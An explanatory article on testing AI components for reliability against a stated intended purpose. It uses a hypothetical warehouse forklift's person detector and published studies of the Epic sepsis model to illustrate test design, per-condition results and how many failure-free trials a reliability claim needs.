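# Testing AI components for reliability and keeping systems to their intended purpose

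## What reliability and intended purpose mean for an AI system

Reliability engineering is the study of how long and how dependably a product does its job. Engineers developed its methods for electronics, aircraft and telephone networks, and now apply many of them to AI systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. Its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) describes an AI system as a machine-based system that produces predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives. Such a system usually has several parts, or components, that engineers can specify and test separately, such as a trained model, a camera or a link to another program. The system's reliability depends on all of its components and on what people use it for, so testing has to start from a statement of its purpose.

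A hypothetical automated forklift carries pallets around a warehouse and stops when its camera-based person detector registers someone in the way. About one person an hour enters its path, and the detector misses about 1 in 1,000 of them. The miss rate is 0.05% in good light and 1% in low light, which accounts for 5% of encounters. The forklift's figures, here and below, are made up to keep the arithmetic simple.

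### The parts of the definition

ISO/IEC TS 5723, a 2022 vocabulary of trustworthiness from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines reliability as an item's ability "to perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, uses the same wording. An item fails whenever its behaviour departs from what was required. A test can measure reliability only after someone has specified the required behaviour, the time interval and the conditions.

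The requirement determines what testers have to measure. If the detector only has to mark every person in an image, they can score it on stored photographs. If the forklift has to stop before it touches the person, they also have to measure delay. Suppose the forklift travels at 2 metres per second, starts to brake half a second after the person appears, and slows at 1.5 metres per second squared. It covers 1 metre before braking and about 1.3 metres while braking, so it stops well short of a person 4 metres ahead. With one more second of computing delay, it needs about 4.3 metres and hits the person, even though the detector marked them correctly. The requirement must also specify whether a needless stop, for a shadow or a hanging strip of plastic, counts as a failure.

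The figure depends just as much on how long the detector runs. With one encounter an hour and a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of getting through *n* hours without a miss is 0.999 to the power *n*. For the same detector, that is 99.2% over an eight-hour shift and 13.5% over a working year of 2,000 hours. The formula holds only if misses are independent, and real ones often aren't, since a single dim corner can produce a run of them. NIST makes reliability a goal for the entire lifetime of the system.

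The miss rate is 0.05% for the 95% of encounters in daylight and 1% for the 5% in low light, so the overall rate is 0.0975%, or roughly 1 in 1,000. Slightly more than half of all misses happen in low light. A team that tests only in daylight will measure a rate of 1 in 2,000, which is correct for daylight but leaves out the conditions that produce most of the misses.

### Accuracy, validity, robustness and safety

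People often use these words as if they were interchangeable with reliability. A system can have one of the properties and lack another.

Accuracy, in the ISO/IEC vocabulary, is the closeness of results to the true values, or to values accepted as true. This definition doesn't cover how long a system keeps working. A detector could label every test photograph correctly, yet be unable to run for a full shift because its software freezes after six hours of continuous use. NIST advises developers to pair any accuracy figure with a realistic test set that represents expected use, and suggests that they may break the results down by segment of the data. Such a breakdown would reveal the forklift's low-light problem.

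Validation means confirming, with objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use. Suppose a warehouse uses a person detector whose specification covers only people standing upright, and the detector meets that specification for months without a failure. It is reliable against its specification, but the specification is wrong for this warehouse, where staff crouch to pick goods from the bottom shelf.

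Robustness is the ability to maintain performance across varied circumstances. A forklift's person detector that works dependably indoors may start to miss people in a rainy yard. It is reliable under its stated conditions but not robust to a departure from them. NIST applies the term more broadly than most engineers would, to include uses that nobody anticipated, and wants systems to limit harm to people even then. It also warns that accuracy and robustness can conflict. For example, tuning the detector closely to one warehouse may well make it worse in the next.

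A safe system, under defined conditions, does not lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. A forklift can be unsafe even if its detector is reliable. The detector may work exactly as required and trigger an abrupt stop while the forklift is carrying a raised pallet, causing the load to slide off and land on a bystander. A safety assessment therefore has to cover the whole machine.

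### Stating a purpose that someone can test

The intended purpose of a system is the use, users, setting and conditions for which its provider says it is meant. A provider might write:

> The forklift uses advanced AI vision to detect people and keep your warehouse safe.

No trial could contradict this. One tester could record a near miss, another a clean week, and both could claim to have confirmed it. Compare:

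> The detector stops the forklift before it touches an adult who walks, stands or crouches in its path, if the person enters the path at least 4 metres ahead. The forklift travels forwards at up to 2 metres per second, on dry, level floors inside the main hall, in light of at least 20 lux. Trained warehouse staff supervise it. Over 2,000 operating hours between inspections, with 5% of encounters below 100 lux, the detector misses no more than 1 in 1,000 such people and causes no more than one needless stop per eight-hour shift. A detection too late to prevent contact counts as a miss. The forklift is not for use outdoors or in reverse.

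A tester can build trials from this, with a dummy at 4 metres, the lights at 20 lux, the forklift at full speed, and a clear rule for pass or fail. The provider should still decide before the trials whether a worker half hidden behind a large box counts as a person in the path, because otherwise each tester will answer differently. Engineers decide separately whether 1 in 1,000 is good enough, with the help of safety integrity levels, which grade from 1 to 4 how dependable a safety function must be.

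The statement's limits on speed, floor, place and light make up its operational design domain, a term from automated driving for the stated conditions in which a system is designed to work. The 5% figure belongs to its operational profile, which records how often each kind of input or condition occurs in real use. Suppose the warehouse adds a night shift, so that half of all encounters now happen in low light. Every encounter is still within the domain and the detector is unchanged, but the miss rate rises to 0.525%, or about 1 in 190. At one encounter an hour, round the clock, that means a miss every eight days instead of every six weeks.

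Foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that the provider can expect, given how people behave. In a busy week, a supervisor will probably send the forklift across the yard to the loading dock, even if the manual prohibits it. Someone may raise the speed limit in the settings to meet a target. Providers can't plan for every unusual use, but they can plan for these by locking the speed setting or testing the forklift in the rain. A customer who regularly sends the forklift across the yard has in effect changed its purpose, which may also shift legal duties from the provider to the customer.

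NIST's *Measure*, part of a companion playbook to the framework, similarly advises organisations to choose tests that show whether a system is fit for purpose and works as claimed, and to define acceptable limits for its errors. NIST has since drafted a method for building such tests. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the draft, published in August 2026, sets out four stages for building an evaluation around an organisation's own objectives, as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests.

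### Why learned components differ from ordinary software

Ordinary software also fails, sometimes badly, but the programmer who writes the forklift's speed limiter starts from a rule (cut the power above 2 metres per second), and a reviewer can check the code against it. Nobody can write such a rule for a person detector, because it would have to describe every crouching, turning or half-hidden person in terms of pixel brightness. Instead, the developers collect labelled photographs, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels.

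The photographs are a very incomplete substitute for a specification. There are more than 10^24,000 possible greyscale images of only 100 by 100 pixels with 256 levels of brightness. Many ordinary programs also accept more inputs than anyone could try, but a tester who reads the limiter's code can see that it treats all speeds below the limit alike, and can test just a handful of them. Nobody knows in advance which images the detector will treat alike, so success on one photograph is weaker evidence about similar images.

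An AI system's behaviour comes from data, and so many of its faults do too. If every worker in the training photographs wore an orange vest, the detector may respond to vests rather than people, and the team may not learn this until it misses a visitor in a grey coat. NIST distinguishes AI from traditional software by this dependence on training data and by its new failure modes. NIST's framework adds that training data may change over time, sometimes unexpectedly, and affect how a system functions in ways that are hard to understand.

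Small changes in an input can also flip the output. The detector turns each image into a score between 0 and 1 and triggers a stop above, say, 0.5. A worker in front of a cluttered shelf might score 0.52 in one frame and 0.49 in the next because a lamp flickered, even though the two frames look the same to a person. Engineers know which physical changes push a simple light barrier's signal across its threshold, but they mostly don't know this for a model with millions of internal numbers. People can also search for such changes on purpose. NIST counts the resulting inputs, known as adversarial examples, among the common security concerns for AI.

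NIST calls current AI systems brittle and writes that they do not transfer well outside the environment of their training. That is a sweeping judgement about a very mixed class of systems, and the brittleness of a particular detector has to be measured. The advice that follows from it seems sound either way: test locally, keep monitoring, and look past averages to conditions where failures cluster and could do serious harm, such as low light for the forklift.

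### How governments state the principle

Under Australia's voluntary AI Ethics Principles, which the federal government published in 2019, AI systems should reliably operate in accordance with their intended purpose throughout their life cycle. The principles leave the provider to decide how long and under what conditions a system must work, and what failure rate is acceptable.

NIST's framework is more detailed, and its text is due to change. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST still listed the revision as in progress in August 2026, and no revised version seems to have appeared by November. None of those subjects is part of the definition of reliability, though NIST could change more than the White House asked.

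US bank supervisors also start with purpose. "Defined Purpose and Permitted Use" is the first component of the framework for bank examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026). The document uses "Super Intelligence" where older ones use "AI" because a presidential order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to use that term. The new name does not change existing regulations or mark a technical milestone (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

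The US military has the most explicit version. Under the "Reliable" principle that the Department of Defense adopted in February 2020, its AI capabilities must have "explicit, well-defined uses", and the department must test their safety, security and effectiveness within those uses across the whole life cycle. The 2019 draft, in the *DIB AI Principles supporting document* from the department's outside advisers on the Defense Innovation Board, had "domain of use" instead of "uses" and "robustness" instead of "effectiveness". The board's wording was arguably better for a tester, since a domain includes the conditions as well as the task.

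That principle now coexists with a policy that favours speed. The Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, issued an AI strategy in January in which the Secretary lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate where they inhibit rapid fielding. He wants the latest models in use within 30 days of public release, and contracts that permit "any lawful use". Such a broad permission is nearly the opposite of a well-defined use. The two are compatible if the department itself writes a narrow purpose for each system it fields, whatever the contract allows. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes a June memorandum that calls for fielded national security systems to be robust, steerable and controllable.

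The Secretary also ordered officials to bring existing AI guidance into line with the January strategy, so the 2020 wording may not last, though it was still in force in the autumn. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the department's practice in October 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* treats the department's "Responsible AI" approach as implementing the 2020 principles. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, drew on the same review and reported that officials said projects do not always closely follow the department's guidelines. GAO found problems with collaboration and staffing, and recommended that the office in charge define who is responsible for what and fill the gaps in its workforce.

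## Testing a component across its operating conditions

To test a component, a team first derives the component's requirements from the purpose of the whole system and lists the conditions in which the component must meet them. It then chooses test data and a test oracle, which decides whether an output is correct. After testing the component alone and inside the system, the team records where the results stop applying. ISO's specification *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) follows much the same order: safety requirements, data, component tests, integration and checks on the complete AI system.

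ISO/IEC TR 5469, a broader technical report on AI in safety-related equipment, has the same text as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). One of its examples closely resembles the forklift. A driverless truck carries materials around a warehouse, and its cameras feed a neural network that estimates how far away everything is. Ordinary software turns the estimate into a 3D view and stops the motor if it finds a safety violation. Engineers can validate that software under existing standards, so only the network and its output need new methods.

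TR 5469 divides the work on such a network into three stages: acquiring data, inducing knowledge from the data and from human expertise, and processing new inputs to produce outputs. Training belongs to the middle stage. At each stage the team names the properties it wants, picks methods to check them and sets criteria for acceptance. For the forklift's person detector, the checks might look like this:

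| Stage | What happens | What the team checks |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring data | Staff photograph people in warehouses and label them | Whether the photographs include crouching people in low light, and whether labellers agree on who is in the path |
| Inducing knowledge | Training adjusts the detector's internal numbers | Whether the detector works on people and aisles absent from the training set, and whether a second training run gives similar results |
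| Producing outputs | The detector scores each new camera frame | Misses and delay in each condition, and whether a dirty lens or a faulty camera changes them |

The stages help a team find the cause of a failure. Suppose the detector misses crouching workers. If the training photographs contain none, the fault is in the data. If they contain thousands, the team should look at the training. If the detector finds crouching workers on the developers' computer but not on the forklift, the forklift's slower chip may be dropping frames.

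### From the purpose to a list of conditions

The forklift's purpose statement requires a stop before contact with anyone who enters the path at least 4 metres ahead. This requirement applies to the whole machine, so the team has to work out what it means for the detector. At 2 metres per second, the forklift needs 1.3 metres to brake. If the team wants half a metre of clearance, about 2.2 metres remain, which the forklift covers in 1.1 seconds. The brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, which leaves the camera and detector just under 0.8 seconds, or seven full frames at ten frames per second. If a single detection triggers the stop, the detector has to register the person in at least one of those seven frames.

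Some test conditions, such as light and posture, come from the purpose statement. Others come from a hazard and risk analysis, in which engineers list what could injure someone and how. TR 5469 bases four questions about test data on this analysis. Does every dangerous scenario have data? Do the data cover the reasonable variations of each scenario? Are the data numerous and diverse enough? Do the results stay stable across inputs that a person would group together?

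The number of variations grows quickly. If the team picks four factors with three values each, there are 81 combinations. Many faults in ordinary software need only two factors to coincide, so testers often settle for a set of tests in which every pair of values occurs at least once. Nine tests are enough here:

| Test | Light | Posture | Clothing | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bright | Walking | Orange vest | Bare wall |
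| 2 | Bright | Standing | Grey coat | Full shelves |
| 3 | Bright | Crouching | Dark overalls | Hanging plastic |
| 4 | Low | Walking | Grey coat | Hanging plastic |
| 5 | Low | Standing | Dark overalls | Bare wall |
| 6 | Low | Crouching | Orange vest | Full shelves |
| 7 | Backlit | Walking | Dark overalls | Full shelves |
| 8 | Backlit | Standing | Orange vest | Hanging plastic |
| 9 | Backlit | Crouching | Grey coat | Bare wall |

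Four factors make six pairs of columns, and each pair of columns has nine pairs of values, for a total of 54. Each test covers six of them, so nine tests is the minimum, and this table covers each pair of values exactly once. The reduction in tests grows with the number of factors. Thirteen factors with three values each have about 1.6 million combinations, but 15 well-chosen tests cover every pair of values.

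The table also has a gap that matters for the forklift, because crouching in low light occurs only in test 6, where the worker wears an orange vest. If the detector has learned to respond to vests, it will pass all nine tests and still miss a crouching worker in a grey coat in a dim aisle. The nine tests cover only 36 of the 108 possible triples. Covering all of them takes 27 tests, and the team can also add by hand the combinations it fears most. TR 5469 bases the choice of coverage on risk, with pair coverage for medium requirements and a level decided risk by risk for the most demanding ones, which may mean covering triples. No level of coverage helps with a factor that nobody listed, such as a wet floor that reflects the ceiling lamps.

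Each row is also a condition that needs repeated trials, because one success with a crouching dummy is very weak evidence of a low miss rate. The number of trials needed per row is a separate statistical question.

### Test data and the oracle

A model can memorise peculiarities of its training photographs, so testers have to keep the test photographs separate. Two frames taken a tenth of a second apart in the same video are nearly identical, so if one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the score will be too high. The forklift team should therefore split its data by person, day and warehouse instead of by frame. TR 5469 suggests that a separate team or organisation may do the testing.

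Even with a clean split, the score measures accuracy only on a particular set of photographs. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) describes the distinction NIST now draws between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The two can differ and need different calculations. The forklift's owner cares about accuracy across the wider population, which here means everyone who will ever step in front of the forklift.

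The oracle for photographs is usually a person who labels them by a written rule. In an automotive example in TR 5469, two people label each image independently and a third relabels a random 10%. The forklift's images need at least that much care because the detector's required miss rate is so low. If labellers overlook 1 person in 200, their miss rate is five times what the detector is allowed. If the labeller and the detector both overlook a half-hidden worker, the test will record the detector's result as correct.

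Engineers can't label every test input, and for some systems, such as one that learned by playing against copies of itself, they may not know the right answer. In back-to-back testing, they run a different version of the system on the same inputs and look at where the two disagree. This works poorly if both versions learned from the same data, because they will probably make the same mistakes.

Metamorphic testing can find faults without knowing the correct output. The tester changes the input in a way that has a known effect on the correct output. For example, if a warehouse scene contains a person, so does its mirror image, and adding a box in a corner without hiding anyone leaves the number of people the same. The tester runs the person detector on the original and altered frames and counts it as a fault if the two outputs don't have the expected relation.

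Suppose the team mirrors 10,000 frames from its security cameras and finds 30 pairs in which the detector registers a person in only one of the two frames. One output in each of those pairs must be wrong, so the detector made at least 30 errors in 20,000 outputs, or 0.15%. The team can learn this without labelling any frames, but the test sets no upper limit on the errors, because a detector that never registered anyone would also pass. This kind of test also works only if the detector should give the same output before and after the change. Darkening a frame shouldn't remove a person from it, but if the result is darker than 20 lux, the frame is outside the conditions in the purpose statement and the detector isn't required to handle it.

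### Results by condition and corrupted inputs

The forklift's low-light misses show why testers should report results for each condition separately. A real example from medicine is the Epic Sepsis Model, which is built into Epic Systems' patient-record software and scores hospital patients every 15 minutes for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the model's second version on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area.

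The sepsis model's AUC is the chance that it gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The AUC was 0.86 overall and 0.87 for patients under 34, but 0.75 for those over 69, who accounted for just over half of all sepsis cases. With the same alert threshold for everyone, the model wrongly flagged under 1% of patients without sepsis in the youngest group and 32% in the oldest. Age probably accounts for part of the overall AUC. Sepsis was ten times as common in the oldest group as in the youngest, so a model that only ranked old patients above young ones would do fairly well overall but little better than chance within each group.

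Breaking results down makes each estimate less certain, because each group contains fewer cases. Tuttle and colleagues had only 54 cases of sepsis among patients under 34, so the interval around the 0.87 runs from 0.82 to 0.92. Testers can also break results down only by what someone recorded. If nobody noted the light level when a photograph was taken, testers can't separate the forklift's low-light problem from its average result.

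The team can test more conditions with little extra work by adding blur, noise, fog or a lens smear to labelled photographs, each at several strengths. The label stays valid as long as a person can still find the worker in the picture. The team then plots misses against the strength of the corruption and notes where the detector stops meeting its requirement. If the detector fails suddenly at a light smear, the camera needs a cleaning schedule or a different lens cover.

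Testing on artificially corrupted inputs can be misleading, though. A camera in a dim aisle holds its shutter open longer, so a walking person blurs. A daylight photograph darkened on a computer lacks this blur, so the detector may detect the person much more easily. Tests with random noise are also a poor measure of resistance to deliberate attacks. TR 5469 notes that the kinds of model most vulnerable to adversarial examples are in general robust against ordinary noise. For demanding uses, it lists a stricter check, the maximum safe radius, which is the largest distance from an input within which no alteration flips the output. It also says that ensuring robustness in machine learning is currently difficult.

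### Simulators and physical trials

In a simulator, the team can test a thousand cases of a child running out from behind pallets, which would be too dangerous to try in a real warehouse. The simulator also provides a perfect oracle for checking the component's output, because it sets the child's exact position. Engineers can also inject faults that would be hard to stage physically, such as a camera freezing at the moment the brakes weaken.

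Engineers can use the simulator to test the model alone, the complete software on an ordinary computer, or the forklift's real computer and brakes with simulated camera images. TR 5469 recommends running the same scenarios at each level, so that the team doesn't need an impossible number of physical tests. It also warns that no single tool covers every aspect of a system. If the team samples scenarios at random from the operational profile, it can estimate how often failures happen in normal use. Deliberately hard scenarios find more faults, but the team can't use them to estimate a failure rate for the warehouse without reweighting them.

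All of this is worth little if the simulator is wrong. TR 5469 has engineers assess four attributes of a simulator before they rely on it:

- whether it suits the test, given the system's operating conditions;
- whether it can reveal the faults in question;
- whether its code and mathematics are correct;
- whether its results match measurements from the real world.

The effort put into making each part of a simulator accurate should depend on the system's intended purpose. The forklift's simulator needs an accurate model of dim light because over half of the misses happen there, but a system that never operates at night can be tested without an accurate model of a camera in the dark.

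To compare the simulator with the real world, the team might run 200 trials in the hall with a dummy, recreate each one in software, and note where the detector first registers the dummy. Suppose the distances agree to within 10 centimetres in good light, but in low light the real detector registers the dummy 60 centimetres later than the simulated one, because the simulated camera leaves out image noise. At 2 metres per second, that is a delay of 0.3 seconds, or three of the seven available frames. The team can use the simulator for bright scenes, but must improve the camera model or rely on physical trials for dim ones. If it uses those 200 trials to improve the model, it needs fresh trials to check the new version.

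Simulated and real results should be compared scene by scene. A simulator that makes crouching people too easy to find and walking people too hard could still produce the right overall miss rate, but that rate would be wrong if the mix of crouching and walking people changed.

Physical trials include conditions that nobody thought to simulate, such as sunlight off wet shrink-wrap, or a delay that appears only when the forklift's computer is hot. They are slow and expensive, so they cover few conditions, and rare events seldom occur during them. A dummy doesn't move like a person, and staff who know about a trial are likely to be more careful than usual. In TR 5469, engineers repeat the on-site test of the stopping function until the measurements demonstrably stay within limits, but they test the detection of people on a large database whose size depends on the target failure rate.

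### Test scores at a new site

The results of even a careful test may not hold beyond the places and people it sampled. The Epic model is one of the best-studied examples of this, because hundreds of hospitals installed the same product and some of them checked how well it worked.

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. It did badly in several tests by outside researchers. Tuttle and colleagues list AUCs for these tests from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a study at two county emergency departments, concluded that a random alert would have had similar specificity, which is the share of patients without sepsis for whom the model correctly raises no alert. The study had a problem with its oracle because the alerts were live and may have encouraged doctors to order antibiotics and cultures. Those orders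 could have affected both the model's scores and the timing of its alerts.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) give likely reasons for the first version's poor results in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. One is that it used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model can score well in development by reflecting that suspicion. Epic's second version, from 2022, addressed these criticisms and let each hospital tune the model to its own past patients. The company reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites.

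Wong and colleagues then tested the second version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, after it had gone into use. Each site had tuned the model beforehand. To compare the sites, the researchers found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases at each site.

| Health system | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
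| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The ranking of patients transferred better than the first version's record would suggest. Three of the four AUCs are within or above Epic's own range, and the fourth is just below it. The first version, running silently on the same patients, had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84, and the second did better at every site. But the threshold did not transfer. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and the AUC would not have revealed the problem. The forklift has the same weakness because its detector also triggers a stop when a score crosses a fixed threshold.

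The study also leaves out some of the fastest cases. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if no blood count was available. They therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour without a blood count. The AUCs don't apply to these patients, who made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the site.

Conditions can also change at a site where a model is already in use. According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, the University of Michigan paused the first version's alerts in April 2020, within about a month of its first COVID-19 admission, after nurses reported getting too many alerts. A different mix of patients may have made the model less accurate. But accurate alerts can also burden a short-staffed ward, so the nurses' complaints don't show whether its accuracy fell.

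This evidence concerns one company's product and a disease with disputed definitions, so it is too narrow a basis for estimating how much accuracy warehouse cameras would lose. It is still a strong reason to test the component at each site before relying on it there, with particular attention to the threshold.

### From a component score to a system score

The forklift's detector processes individual frames, but the owner cares whether it registers each person at all. If it missed 10% of frames and the misses were independent, the chance of missing a person in all seven frames they were in view would be 0.1 to the power 7, or 1 in 10 million. The actual figure is much higher, at 1 in 1,000, because misses cluster. A worker in a grey coat in front of a grey shelf looks much the same in all seven frames, so a detector that misses one will probably miss the rest.

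This can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Detector A misses every frame of 1 person in 1,000 and a random 10% of frames of everyone else, so it misses about 10% of frames overall. Detector B misses every frame of 1 person in 100 and a random 4% of frames of everyone else, or about 5% overall. B looks twice as good on a test set of single photographs, but on the forklift it misses ten times as many people throughout an encounter. The team can find this out before any physical trial by scoring whole encounters from video instead of separate frames.

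Other parts of the system also change the result. If the forklift stops after one detection, the system can tolerate isolated misses, but every false alarm also triggers a stop. At ten frames per second, an eight-hour shift has 288,000 frames. If the detector wrongly registers a person in 1 frame out of 10,000, the forklift could stop needlessly about 29 times a shift, when the purpose statement allows one. An engineer might therefore require three detections in a row, which removes nearly all isolated false alarms. But if the detector misses a random 10% of frames, this change raises the risk of failing to trigger a stop within seven frames from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 31, although the detector and its score are unchanged.

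Something similar happened with sepsis alerts. Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUC of 0.86 from one score per patient, using the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. A nurse can't pick scores this way, because nobody knows in advance who will develop sepsis or when. When the researchers judged the predictions hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

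Many hospitals mute alerts for several hours after one goes off, to spare the staff. When Tuttle and colleagues added an eight-hour mute to their calculation, the AUC fell to 0.53, hardly better than chance. They think false alerts early in a stay silenced the correct ones closer to the onset of sepsis. Wong and colleagues, by contrast, recommend muting to reduce the number of alerts.

The findings conflict less than they appear to, because Wong and colleagues measured how many alerts muting would remove, while Tuttle and colleagues measured how well the remaining ones worked. The results also come from different versions of the product. The Boston hospitals ran the model without local tuning, while the four tuned sites had per-prediction AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 with a 12-hour horizon. Tuning may account for much of the gap, though the studies also defined sepsis differently. A hospital that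 plans to mute its alerts should run its own test with the mute switched on.

Engineers usually manage complexity by testing parts separately and then testing how they fit together. According to NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a standard on AI testing, this is difficult for many AI systems because models behave unpredictably, the systems' parts influence each other in several directions, and people may use the systems differently in the real setting than in the test. Agents, which are language models that carry out a task in several steps by calling tools, can also take different actions in response to the same request, so testers have to repeat each run.

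Component tests are still worth doing because they're practical to run under thousands of conditions and, when the forklift hits a dummy, they help show whether the detector or the brakes were at fault. But the claim in the purpose statement is about the whole forklift, so only tests of the whole forklift can support it.

### Recording where the results stop applying

A test result is easy to misuse once it has left the team that produced it. A buyer who reads "misses 1 in 1,000" may not know that the trials took place on dry floors. NIST would have evaluators document what they could and could not measure, how uncertain and how general the results are, and how their applicability may change over time or in different surroundings. For the forklift, the record might read:

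> We tested the detector in the main hall with adults and adult-sized dummies, walking, standing and crouching, in 20 to 800 lux and at speeds of up to 2 metres per second. The tests covered all pairs of light, posture, clothing and background conditions, but covered triples only in low light. We used simulator results only for bright scenes. We did not test people on ladders, people carrying large boxes, two people at once, or wet floors. The results apply to camera model C and detector version 3.1 with a threshold of 0.5. The low-light trials should be repeated if the lamps or the shelving change.

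The list of untested conditions is probably the most useful part. With it, the warehouse manager knows to keep ladders out of the forklift's aisles or pay for more trials. Naming the threshold and the detector version also matters, because changing either can alter the miss rate.

There is no settled international standard for such records or for the tests behind them. TR 5469 is a guide, and much of it lists methods that engineers have to choose from. NIST intends to expand its outline on testing into a full draft and submit it to the American committee that takes part in ISO and IEC work on AI, after which experts from other countries can change it. NIST still listed the testing document as an outline on 30 July 2026, though a companion draft on documentation for models and datasets had reached its first public version that month. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*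 (2026), the draft evaluation method from August, is a separate document and was open for comment until 6 October.

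## How much testing a reliability claim needs

The forklift's purpose statement allows its detector to miss no more than 1 in 1,000 people. A team can choose its test conditions and oracle well and still run too few trials to support that figure. Detecting all of the first 100 people would not be enough, because a detector that misses 1 in 100 would do the same more than a third of the time.

### A test with no misses

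If the detector's true miss rate is *p*, it registers one person with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* people in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, provided the encounters are independent. The team wants *n* to be so large that a detector exactly at the limit would rarely manage this by luck. If "rarely" means 5% of the time, the test has a confidence level of 95%. For a confidence level *C*, (1 − *p*)^*n* must be no more than 1 − *C*, and taking logarithms gives the smallest test that will do:

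> *n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

With *C* at 95% and *p* at 0.001, this is 2,994.2, so the team needs 2,995 encounters without a miss. At one encounter an hour, that takes 125 days of continuous running. At 99% confidence, the team needs 4,603 encounters. Since ln(0.05) is close to −3, engineers often divide 3 by the miss rate. A claim of one miss in 100,000 encounters therefore needs about 300,000 encounters, or 34 years for one forklift running continuously. A fleet of 100 forklifts would need about four months, if they all run the same version in similar warehouses.

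A confidence level of 95% means that a detector at or beyond the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. It is not the probability that a detector which passes is good enough, because that also depends on how many of the detectors submitted are bad. For example, if a supplier submits only bad detectors, any that pass will be bad.

The test also rejects many good detectors. The forklift's detector meets the requirement with a miss rate of 0.0975%, but it has only about a 5% chance of completing 2,995 encounters without a miss. To have an 80% chance of passing, a detector would need a miss rate of about 0.0075%, or 1 in 13,400, which is far below the requirement.

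### What one miss does to the count

Suppose the detector misses one of the 2,995 people. The team can then claim only about 1 in 630 at 95% confidence. To claim 1 in 1,000 despite the miss, it needs a test in which a detector at the limit would rarely have one miss or none:

> (1 − *p*)^*n* + *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) ≤ 1 − *C*

The second term is the chance of exactly one miss. The smallest *n* is now 4,742, 58% more than before. Each further miss allowed adds another term and requires more encounters, but a longer test that allows a few misses is less likely to fail a good detector. The last column below gives the chance that a detector with half the permitted miss rate would pass.

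| Misses allowed | Encounters needed to claim 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence | Chance that a detector missing 1 in 2,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 31% |
| 2 | about 6,300 | 39% |
| 5 | about 10,500 | 57% |
| 10 | about 17,000 | 77% |

The team has to pick a row before it starts testing. Suppose it plans to stop at 2,995 trials if there are no misses, and to continue to 4,742 if there is one. A detector exactly at the limit then has two chances to pass, and will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If the engineers retrain the detector to fix the miss, they have to start counting again, because the earlier successes came from a different model.

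### When the mix of conditions changes

The encounters in the test must occur in the same proportions as in use, because the detector's overall rate of 0.0975% is a weighted average of 0.05% in good light and 1% in low light. If the warehouse dims its lamps to save electricity and low-light encounters rise from 5% to 25%, the average becomes

> 0.75 × 0.05% + 0.25 × 1% = 0.2875%

or about 1 in 350. The miss rate has nearly tripled with no change to the model. The detector had very little room to begin with, as it meets the requirement only while low light accounts for less than 5.3% of encounters.

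A failure-free test would give little warning of this. Of 2,995 encounters in the original mix, only about 150 take place in low light, and 150 successes can support only a claim of 1 in 50 for those conditions. A team that can't predict the mix could run 2,995 encounters in good light and another 2,995 in low light. If the detector misses nobody in either set, the claim of 1 in 1,000 holds at 95% confidence for any mix of the two, because the miss rate for a mix can't exceed the higher of the two separate rates. The forklift's detector would almost certainly fail the low-light half, which a buyer with a night shift would want to know. Monitoring is needed to detect changes in the mix after installation.

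### Conditions for using the formula

A supplier may offer a record of 300,000 failure-free encounters from its other customers. If those customers' warehouses were brighter or their staff all wore orange vests, the record is evidence about a different operational profile, however long it is. The encounters must also all involve the same system. That is hard to achieve in the 34-year test, because no supplier would leave a detector unchanged for that long and a camera wouldn't last.

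Errors in the oracle also change the number of trials needed. Suppose the people who check the trials notice only half of the detector's misses. A detector that misses 1 in 1,000 then seems to miss 1 in 2,000, so the team needs about 5,990 encounters with no observed miss to support the original claim. The team can calculate this number only if it knows how often its checkers overlook a miss.

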